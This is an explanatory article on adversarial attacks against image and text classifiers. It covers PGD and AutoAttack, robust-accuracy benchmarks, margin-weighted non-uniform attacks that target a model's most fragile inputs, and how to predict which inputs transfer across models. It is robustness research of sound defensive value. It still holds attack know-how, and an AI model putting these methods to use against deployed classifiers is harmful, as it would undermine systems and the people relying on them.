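# Non-uniform adversarial attacks: when the attacker picks the inputs a classifier is weakest on

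## What is an adversarial attack, and what does robust accuracy average over?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are programs, now nearly always neural networks, that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually measure how well a classifier resists attack by its robust accuracy, the percentage of test images it still labels correctly after they attack each image once. Every image counts equally, so this figure can be far too high for a non-uniform attack, in which the attacker samples some images more often than others.

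Researchers usually test attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Its test set has 10,000 photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network turns those numbers into ten class probabilities that add up to one, and predicts the class with the highest probability.

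### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the attacker's change, or perturbation. The changed image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand condition means that the network misclassifies the changed image. The right-hand condition keeps the size of the change within a perturbation limit, ε. This limit stands in for "looks the same to a person", because nobody has a good formula for that.

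The size of an attacker's change to an image depends on the norm, the rule for combining 3,072 separate changes into one number. The l-infinity norm takes the largest single change. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the standard l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker can move it anywhere between 112 and 128, and can also move every other value in the picture by up to 8. The l2 norm squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root, so a limit on it restricts the changes taken together. The usual limit is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker can shift every value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, or shift a single value by half its range and leave the rest unchanged.

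Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such small changes matter, using only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are $n$ input values and the weights have average size $m$. If the attacker shifts every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$. Each shift is too small to see, but their combined effect grows with $n$, which is in the thousands even for a thumbnail.

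The cause of adversarial examples is still unsettled. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in roughly 10 to 20. A region that large passes close to almost any picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture into it.

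### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the loss, which measures how wrong the network is and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attacker then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step.

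Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. In their version it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss.
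4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the edge of the permitted range (and keep it a legal colour).
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss. Take the red value of 120 again, with a limit of 8 and steps of 2. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The extra rounds pay off for the attacker. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks got 87.3% of clean images right, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

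The attacker needs the network's weights to compute that gradient. An attacker who has them is called a white-box attacker, and one who doesn't is called a black-box attacker. A black-box attacker can send the target many slightly different images and keep the changes that lower its confidence. Or the attacker can train or download a surrogate model, run PGD on it, and submit the resulting images to the target. These attacks often transfer to the target, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a wide variety of models with different designs and training data misclassify the same adversarial examples.

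How well adversarial images transfer depends heavily on the surrogate. When Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy of their network, the target classified 64.2% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 50.0% under the white-box attack. When the surrogate had the same design but ordinary training, the target classified 86.0% correctly, barely below its score on clean images. The attacker therefore has to guess which defence the target uses in order to choose an effective surrogate.

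### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used the same attack as a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimization outside them. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and then repeats with the next batch. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute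 as an ordinary one.

The best-known variant is TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) by Zhang, Xing and colleagues. It adds to the ordinary loss on the clean image a penalty for the largest change that a permitted perturbation can cause in the network's predictions. The trainer sets the penalty's weight to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for steadier predictions.

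### Measuring robust accuracy

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images for which no adversarial example exists within the limit. Nobody can search every permitted perturbation of a 3,072-number image, so testers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is only an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed on some of those images too.

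That caveat mattered in practice for several years. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how plain PGD can fail without anyone noticing. If a network is so confident that its probability for the correct label rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. It scored 79.67% under a gradient attack on that loss, which would have made it look almost fully robust, but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

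That set is AutoAttack, and it remains the standard test. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the usual loss;
- the same algorithm run on a loss that compares the network's top few scores and does not fade when the network is very confident;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and needs no gradients.

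AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Testing with PGD alone still overstates a model's robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one network has 51.31% robust accuracy under fifty-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

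RobustBench, a public leaderboard, collects AutoAttack scores for published models, along with any lower score that a more specialised attack has achieved. On its CIFAR-10 list for the l-infinity limit of 8/255, a network with ordinary training gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0.0% after attack. A network trained with the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues gets 44.04% right after attack. The top network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained on 300 million synthetic images and gets 93.68% right on clean images and 73.71% after attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. Every entry dates from 2024 or earlier, so the list may be missing newer work.

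In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, as the most robust because it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to the modification lowers its score to 73.10%. Another entry, ranked sixteenth, falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers add adversarial examples made by attacking the network it was built from. Attacking this surrogate worked better than a direct white-box attack on the entry, presumably because the entry's own gradients were misleading.

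These percentages mean little without the norm and the limit. Across the models that Bunzel took from RobustBench, mean robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.44% for l-infinity at 8/255 and 76.36% for l2 at 0.5, mostly because the l2 limit is the weaker threat. A robust accuracy of 100% is also not a sensible target. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy would peak near 90%, because the other tenth or so of images no longer looked like their labeled classes.

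### Margin, and what the average leaves out

Whether an image survives an attack is a yes-or-no matter, but some images are much closer to failing than others. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, measure the closeness by the margin, the model's probability for the correct label minus its highest probability for a wrong one:

$$\text{margin}(x,y) = p(y \mid x) - \max_{c \neq y} p(c \mid x).$$

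A cat photograph that gets 0.50 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog" has a margin of 0.05. A truck that gets 0.90 for "truck" and at most 0.04 for anything else has a margin of 0.86. The margin is negative when the network is wrong. A small positive margin suggests that the image is near the boundary where the label changes and is therefore fragile, meaning that a small perturbation can flip its label.

The margin is a rough guide to robustness and works best for comparing images within one network. Salvatore and colleagues note that ordinary networks often give CIFAR-10 images a confidence of 95% or more, while robust networks give the images they get right about 60% to 70%. Ordinary networks therefore have larger margins on clean images, even though they have almost no robustness.

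Robust accuracy keeps none of this detail. Give each of the $N$ test images a value $r_i$, equal to 1 if the network still labels it correctly after the attack and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

For the RobustBench leader, 7,371 of the 10,000 values are ones. The other 2,629 are zeros, which Zhang and colleagues separate into natural error and boundary error. The network misclassifies 632 of these images without any attack (natural error) and the other 1,997 only when they are attacked (boundary error). An image that the network still classifies correctly under attack adds the same amount to the score whether its margin is 0.01 or 0.80.

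The formula can also be read as a probability. If an attacker draws a test image at random, with every image equally likely, and attacks it as hard as the limit allows, the attack has a 73.71% chance of failing. The attacker chooses the perturbation but not the image, so the calculation takes the worst case over $\delta$ and then a plain average over $x$. Adversarial training has the same structure, with the maximum inside the brackets and the average outside. Zeng and colleagues call the assumption that all images are equally likely unrealistic in both evaluation and training, because an attacker who can compute margins has no reason to treat a truck with a margin of 0.86 and a cat with a margin of 0.05 alike.

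## What does a non-uniform attacker do differently?

The main definition of a non-uniform attack comes from Zeng and colleagues (2020; published at AAAI 2021). Their attacker keeps to the usual perturbation limit but samples an image more often if its margin after perturbation is lower. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, this sampling cut accuracy from 53.38% to 19.78%. Ordinary testing still has the gap that Zeng and colleagues pointed to. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) object that even a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

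### The sampling rule

The attacker runs PGD on every test image and records the margin $m_i$ of each perturbed image, which is negative wherever the attack has succeeded. The attacker then samples image $i$ with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-\alpha m_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\alpha m_j}} .$$

When the concentration α is 0, every image has probability $1/N$, which is a uniform attack. At higher values, if two images have margins that differ by $d$, the attacker picks the one with the lower margin $e^{\alpha d}$ times as often as the other. Suppose an attack leaves a cat photograph with a margin of 0.05 and a truck photograph with a margin of 0.86. At α = 2, the attacker submits the cat about five times as often as the truck. Margins range from −1 to 1, so the ratio between any two images' probabilities is at most $e^{2\alpha}$, or about 7 at α = 1 and 55 at α = 2.

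To compute the margins, the attacker needs the correct labels and the network's probabilities for the perturbed images, both of which a white-box attacker has.

Suppose a test set has five images, and PGD leaves them with margins of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.6. Three images survive and two fail. At α = 2 the five exponentials are 0.20, 0.45, 0.82, 1.49 and 3.32, which add up to 6.28. The surviving images account for 1.47 of that, so the network is right 1.47/6.28 = 23.4% of the time. The table gives each image's share of the attacker's attempts, rounded, at four values of α.

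| Margin after attack | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 13.2% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 17.9% | 13.0% | 2.6% |
| −0.2 | 20% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| −0.6 | 20% | 36.0% | 52.9% | 85.2% |
| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **39.9%** | **23.4%** | **3.2%** |

The network and the perturbations are the same in every column, and only the sampling changes. The image at −0.2 is sampled less often at α = 5 than under a uniform attack, even though the attack on it succeeds, because the attacker spends most attempts on the single worst image. As α grows without limit, accuracy goes to zero if even one image fails. If no image fails, accuracy stays at 100% for every α, because sampling changes only how often each image is attacked.

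### Three measures of accuracy

Zeng and colleagues report three accuracies for each network. One is ordinary robust accuracy. Another is weighted robust accuracy, which keeps the same perturbations and counts each image in proportion to its sampling probability. With $r_i$ again 1 for a surviving image and 0 for a failing one,

$$\text{weighted robust accuracy} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\, r_i .$$

The 2020 preprint multiplies this sum by an extra $1/N$, which must be a slip because the probabilities already add up to one. With the extra factor, the five-image example would score 12% under a uniform attack instead of 60%, and no network could score above 0.01% on a test set of 10,000 images. The preprint reports far higher scores, so its calculations can't have included the factor. Zeng and colleagues dropped it from the formulas in the AAAI version.

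For the remaining measure, the attacker also builds the perturbation differently. Instead of raising the loss $L$, PGD now raises $e^{-\alpha m} L$, the loss multiplied by the image's sampling weight. A fixed weight would make no difference here, because each PGD step uses only the sign of the gradient. But the weight changes as the image changes, and the gradient of the product is

$$e^{-\alpha m}\left(\nabla L - \alpha L\, \nabla m\right).$$

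The factor in front is positive, so it doesn't affect the sign. The extra term inside the brackets pushes the image towards a lower margin as well as a higher loss, and it pushes harder as α grows. This makes failing images fail by more, so the attacker samples them more often.

### Results on ordinary defences

Zeng and colleagues tested networks trained in two standard ways, with PGD adversarial training and with TRADES, on three collections of images. All the attacks used the l-infinity norm, with colour values running from 0 to 1:

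- **MNIST** consists of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The network had seven layers, and the attack took 40 steps with a limit of 0.3.
- **CIFAR-10** was tested on a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The attack took 20 steps with a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.
- **Tiny ImageNet** has small photographs in 200 classes. The network was a 50-layer ResNet, and the attack took 10 steps with a limit of 0.016, or about 4/255.

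The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column the attacker also builds the perturbations from the weighted loss.

| Images | Training | Uniform attack | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 2, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 93.95 | 74.85 | 56.10 | 35.32 | 35.04 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 95.59 | 83.18 | 70.07 | 52.15 | 51.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 49.29 | 25.09 | 17.33 | 11.66 | 9.72 |
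| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 53.38 | 33.36 | 25.92 | 19.78 | 17.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 22.27 | 14.33 | 11.42 | 9.04 | 7.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 27.90 | 20.57 | 17.74 | 15.33 | 12.58 |

The sampling causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. For the TRADES network on CIFAR-10, sampling at α = 2 lowers accuracy by 33.6 percentage points, and the weighted loss lowers it by another 2.6. On MNIST, the weighted loss has little effect.

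MNIST is probably the most striking case, because both networks appear to have nearly solved it under a uniform attack. They differ by less than two points under that attack and by almost 17 at α = 2.

Choosing the images can also lower accuracy more than enlarging the perturbation does. Zeng and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation limit of 0.0078, a quarter of the usual one. At this limit, the TRADES network got 76.89% right under a uniform attack and 45.08% under a non-uniform attack with α = 2. The second figure is lower than the 53.38% it got under a uniform attack at the full limit. The PGD-trained network fell to 32.55% under the non-uniform attack at the quarter limit, compared with 49.29% under the uniform attack at the full limit.

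Some of these failures have little to do with perturbations. The rule gives the most weight to negative margins, and an image that the network misclassifies without any attack will nearly always have a negative margin after one. The TRADES network misclassifies 17.07% of clean CIFAR-10 images, over a third of the 46.62% it misclassifies under attack. On Tiny ImageNet the share is about three quarters. An attacker who just wants a wrong answer won't care about the difference, but a low weighted score partly reflects ordinary mistakes, which a defender might fix by improving clean accuracy.

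Measured accuracy also depends on the attack. When Zeng and colleagues ran PGD on a loss based directly on the margin, robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 TRADES network fell from 53.38% to 49.50%, and weighted robust accuracy at α = 1 fell from 33.36% to 25.64%. Weighted accuracy fell more, presumably because this attack drives failing images to lower margins, which raises their weights.

Increasing the steps from 20 to 100 with the usual loss lowered robust accuracy by about two points but slightly raised weighted robust accuracy, to 33.42%. This is odd because the weighted figure should fall by a point or more if the attack succeeds on another two per cent of the images. The two columns may come from separate runs, and it seems unwise to read much into differences of a point or two anywhere in these results.

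The baselines are also old. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey scores over 20 points higher than the TRADES network here. Zeng and colleagues used PGD instead of AutoAttack, so even their uniform figures are probably too high.

### How much more often does the attacker pick failing images?

A fall from 95.59% to 52.15% is hard to compare with a fall from 53.38% to 19.78%, because the starting points are so different. Working out how strongly the attacker favoured failing images in each case makes the comparison easier.

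Write $A$ for the accuracy under a uniform attack and $B$ for the weighted accuracy. Surviving images make up a share $A$ of the test set and receive a share $B$ of the attacker's attempts, so the attacker samples an average surviving image $B/A$ times as often as a uniform attacker would. Failing images make up $1-A$ of the test set and receive $1-B$ of the attempts, which gives $(1-B)/(1-A)$. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the sampling ratio:

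$$R = \frac{A\,(1-B)}{(1-A)\,B} .$$

For the CIFAR-10 TRADES network at α = 2, $A$ = 0.5338 and $B$ = 0.1978. The attacker samples failing images 1.72 times as often as a uniform attacker would and surviving images 0.37 times as often, so $R$ is about 4.6. For the MNIST TRADES network, $R$ is about 20. Only 4.41% of the MNIST images fail, but the attacker uses them in 47.85% of its attempts, almost eleven times their natural share.

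| Images | Training | Sampling ratio at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 28 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 4.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 2.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 2.1 |

The same α = 2 describes a very selective attacker on MNIST and a fairly mild one on Tiny ImageNet because the margins are more spread out on MNIST. If all surviving images had one margin and all failing images another, $R$ would equal $e^{\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the gap between them. At α = 2, the MNIST ratio of 20 corresponds to a gap of 1.5, out of a possible 2, and the Tiny ImageNet ratio of 4.6 to a gap of about 0.77. The MNIST network has very high confidence in both its right and wrong predictions, so the sampling rule produces extreme weights.

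The formula also works in reverse. Given a robust accuracy and an assumed ratio, the weighted accuracy is

$$B = \frac{A}{A + R\,(1-A)} .$$

The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under a uniform attack. If an attacker sampled the images the network fails on 4.6 times as often as the others, accuracy would be about 38%. The 38% is calculated rather than measured, and the network's real margins could produce a higher or lower ratio at any given α. But it suggests that the choice of images still matters, despite better defences since 2020.

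### Does α describe any real attacker?

All these numbers depend on α, which is a free choice. Zeng and colleagues treat it as the attacker's power and test values up to 2, but they don't tie any value to an actual attacker. They also write that the attack on the distribution of images "might be unconstrained", and an unconstrained attacker would have no reason to stop at α = 2. Someone who knows the margin of every perturbed image already knows which attacks worked, and could submit only those, reducing accuracy to zero. An attacker with a moderate α has the same information but still submits some images despite knowing that they won't fool the network. That makes sense only if something else restricts the attacker, and how low accuracy can go under explicit restrictions is a separate calculation.

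A more technical problem is that the effect of α depends on the network's confidence. Suppose a defender makes a network half as confident, which halves every margin but changes no predicted label. In the five-image example, the weights at α = 2 would then be what they were at α = 1, and accuracy would rise from 23.4% to 39.9% even though no image had become harder to attack.

This could distort comparisons between defences. On CIFAR-10 at α = 2, the TRADES network leads the PGD-trained one by 8.1 points, 19.78% to 11.66%. But the attacker was less selective against the TRADES network, with a ratio of 4.6 compared with 7.4 for the PGD-trained one. If the ratio were 7.4 for both, the TRADES network would score about 13.5%, a lead of under two points. The TRADES network's smaller margins might mean that its failures are less severe, which would be a real benefit, or only that it is less confident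 about everything, and the accuracies alone aren't enough to tell which.

There is a better justification for the exponential form than Zeng and colleagues gave. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study averages that give exponentially more weight to examples with high losses. They show that such an average is what an adversary achieves by choosing the weights to make the loss as large as possible, while paying a penalty for moving away from equal weights. With the negative margin in place of the loss, the attacker's problem is

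$$\max_{q}\;\left[\;\sum_i q_i\,(-m_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i q_i \log (N q_i)\;\right],$$

and the solution is exactly the sampling rule above. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal sampling, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the attacker samples all images equally and grows as the sampling becomes more concentrated. So $1/\alpha$ is the price of being selective. An attacker with a high α can pick favourites cheaply, and one with α near zero finds it too expensive to do so at all.

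Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, use the same penalty to choose weights for training. They class Zeng and colleagues' weights as heuristic and derive their own exponential weights from the loss instead of the margin. Someone still has to set the strength of the penalty, so it justifies making the weights exponential but doesn't determine how large α should be.

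It also shows that the rule isn't the most damaging one for accuracy, because this attacker is trying to lower the average margin. Accuracy depends only on whether an image fails, so favouring an image at −0.6 over one at −0.2 doesn't help lower it. In the five-image example, an attacker could depart as far from equal sampling as the α = 2 attacker does, but sample the two failing images equally often, and likewise the three surviving ones. Accuracy would then be 18.3% instead of 23.4%.

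Comparing α with an attacker who needs no margins gives it some real-world meaning. Sow and colleagues cite adversarial training that reaches about 49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 overall but only 14% on the weakest class. An attacker who submits only pictures from that class therefore reduces the network's accuracy to 14%. The PGD-trained network of Zeng and colleagues also starts at 49%, and its weighted accuracy falls below 14% between α = 1.5 and α = 2. The networks differ, so the match is rough, but it suggests that the upper end of the tested range isn't absurd, since an attacker can do about as much damage by submitting pictures from only one class.

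The weighted accuracies are best read as a curve over α, which shows how quickly a network's score falls as the attacker gets more selective. A single point on the curve, such as 19.78%, isn't an estimate of how the network would do against any particular attacker.

### Non-uniform perturbations are something else

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) uses a very similar name for a different idea. Its perturbations vary across the features of a single input (the numbers that describe it). The definition doesn't depend on how often the attacker picks each input.

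They replace the usual limit $\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$ with

$$\|\Omega\,\delta\| \leq \varepsilon ,$$

where Ω is a matrix that sets how costly it is to change each feature. In the simplest case Ω has one number per feature. A feature with the number 2 can move only half as far as a feature with the number 1. A fuller matrix can also link features, so that a change that breaks their usual relationship uses up more of the limit.

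This matters mainly outside images. Every colour value in a photograph is the same kind of quantity, so one limit for all of them is reasonable. A credit application lists features such as age, income and number of dependents, which have different scales and are often correlated. In malware detection, changing some features would break the program. Erdemir and colleagues found that attacks that add bytes to a Windows program without changing what it does affect only three groups among the 2,381 features in their dataset. Networks they trained adversarially with non-uniform limits resisted such attacks better than networks trained with one limit for every feature, at about the same average perturbation size.

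## Are some inputs more fragile than others, and for every model?

An attacker gains from choosing inputs only if some inputs are more fragile than others. An attacker who can't compute margins on the target and uses a surrogate model instead also needs both models to be fragile on the same inputs. Experiments on image classifiers give fairly good evidence that both conditions hold. For text classifiers, an input that is fragile under one attack may not be fragile under another.

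### How much images differ

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) compared photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, on seven networks. These ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to two newer transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L. The study used only the 19,025 validation images that all seven networks classified correctly. This excludes every image that at least one network got wrong, so fragility probably varies more in the full set.

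Besides attacks, they tried plain distortions, either adding random noise or changing the contrast by raising or lowering every colour value by the same amount. No value could move by more than 38 out of 255. These distortions flipped the label of 9,615 images, about half, on at least one of the seven networks. The share for any single network would be lower, and the limit is almost five times the usual 8/255. But the 9,615 images were also much easier to attack. Their adversarial versions transferred between networks far more often than those of the other 9,410.

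Each image had 42 chances to transfer, from each of the seven networks to each of the other six. On average over three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times.

Ozbulak and colleagues predicted part of this difference by dividing the clean image's second-highest class probability by its highest. If those probabilities are 0.45 and 0.50, the ratio is 0.90. The ratio's correlation with the number of transfers was between 0.42 and 0.58, depending on the attack.

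The table shows the percentage of attacks that transferred between the two transformers for the tenth of images with the lowest ratios (the hardest to attack), all images, and the tenth with the highest ratios. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small l2 change that flips the label with a chosen confidence. MI-FGSM resembles PGD but carries momentum from one step to the next.

| Surrogate and target | Attack | Hardest tenth | All images | Easiest tenth |
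|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to ViT-B | Carlini–Wagner | 12.3 | 26.7 | 56.9 |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | PGD | 52.6 | 67.2 | 86.0 |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | MI-FGSM | 78.4 | 84.6 | 91.2 |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | Carlini–Wagner | 3.8 | 14.6 | 44.2 |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | PGD | 27.5 | 44.7 | 72.8 |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | MI-FGSM | 50.3 | 63.6 | 75.7 |

The choice of image matters most when the attack transfers poorly. When transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded almost twelve times as often on the easiest tenth of images as on the hardest tenth, while MI-FGSM succeeded only 1.5 times as often.

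All of these rates are probably higher than a real black-box attack would achieve, because Ozbulak and colleagues checked the other networks' predictions after every step and kept any version that worked. A real attacker may not get that feedback. The comparison between tenths should be more reliable than the rates.

Their headline result is weaker evidence. They drew 10,000 random sets of 1,000 images and found that the transfer rate differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between sets. Chance alone would produce roughly that gap between the highest and lowest of 10,000 sets for any yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 45%, even if every image were equally fragile.

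### Do models share their fragile images?

A perturbation that transfers poorly doesn't show that the image is safe on the other network. The image may be close to the boundary on both networks but in different directions, so that each needs its own perturbation. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, therefore measured the images themselves. Write $\hat\delta_n^{(k)}$ for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes network $k$'s label for image $n$. The image is "universally attackable" for a set of networks $\mathcal{M}$ if

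$$\max_{k \in \mathcal{M}} \hat\delta_n^{(k)} < \varepsilon_a ,$$

which means that a perturbation smaller than the threshold $\varepsilon_a$ exists for every network in the set. The perturbation can be different for each one.

Adding a network to the set can remove images from the universally attackable share but never add any. How fast the share shrinks depends on how many fragile images the networks have in common. Suppose half of all images are fragile on each of four networks. The universal share would be 50% if the networks had all their fragile images in common, and about 6% if fragility were independent across networks. Raina and Gales plotted the share for three networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and the universal curve ran below all three individual curves.

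They then tested whether a detector could find universally attackable images without access to the target. For each of the three networks, they trained a small second network to predict whether an image was fragile from the original network's internal encoding of it. They averaged the three predictions and tested the result on new images and a fourth network, a wide ResNet. They scored the detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are fragile) with recall (the share of fragile images that are flagged). It scored 0.682 on CIFAR-10 and 0.831 on CIFAR-100, where 1 is perfect.

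These scores are less impressive than they look. Simply flagging the images on which the three known networks had the lowest confidence scored 0.643 and 0.827. Flagging every image can also score well when fragile images are common. If a share $p$ of images is fragile, flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which is 0.75 when 60% of images are fragile.

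The detector's best F1 was only 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.018 on CIFAR-100 at finding images that were fragile on the target but on none of the other three networks. Raina and Gales report the best F1 over all thresholds, including one low enough to flag every image, so the same formula, $2p/(1+p)$, can't exceed those scores. At most about 0.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.9% of CIFAR-100 images were therefore fragile on the target alone, compared with about 6% in the independent case above, where half of all images are fragile on each network. An attacker who picked every image that was fragile on at least one of the three surrogates would have missed very few of the target's fragile images, though many of the images picked might still have been robust on the target.

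The ranking of images by fragility also depends little on the attack. Raina and Gales measured the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image, using the fast gradient sign method and five other attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The rank correlations between the fast gradient sign method and the other attacks were nearly all between 0.82 and 0.95.

However, all four networks were trained in the ordinary way on the same data. A target trained adversarially or on private data might share fewer fragile images with a surrogate.

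### Text classifiers

The results differ for text. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023) uses the same method to find fragile film reviews and tweets. The known models were BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, and the target was Electra, all language models with about 110 million parameters. The attacks replace words with near-synonyms, and the size of a perturbation measures how much the meaning changes.

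When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, it worked better on the unseen model than confidence did. For universally attackable inputs, it scored 0.281 on the reviews and 0.435 on the tweets, compared with 0.110 and 0.300 for the known models' confidence. It did no better than confidence when tested on a different attack. The two attacks' rankings of the inputs were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.17.

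Raina and Gales attribute this to each attack's rules. One attack takes synonyms from a dictionary and another from a language model, so a review with an easy substitution under one set of rules may have none under the other. Image attacks with the same norm and limit all search the same set of perturbations, which is probably why their rankings agree.

Film reviews still differ in fragility, but much less when an attacker can use several methods. Four attacks on BERT each fooled the model on 64% to 81% of the reviews it had classified correctly, and at least one attack succeeded on 96.1% of them. If the attacks had succeeded independently of each other, about 0.3% of the reviews would have withstood all four. The actual figure was 3.9%, which suggests that a small group of reviews is hard to attack by any of these methods.

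### Some classes are much weaker than others

Fragility also differs between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once with ordinary training and once with PGD adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two classes with the highest error after ordinary training and for two with low error. The attack is PGD with an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

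| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Automobile | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |

After ordinary training, accuracy under attack was zero in every class, so a white-box attacker at this limit would gain nothing by choosing inputs. Adversarial training protects some classes much more than others, and it lowers clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats but only 4.3 for automobiles.

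The adversarially trained network averaged about 44% accuracy under attack, but only 17% on cats. Class is only a coarse guide to fragility, though. Cats make up 10% of the test images and only about 15% of the failures, and a third of the automobiles fail too. An attacker who can identify individual fragile images could gain far more than one who chooses by class.

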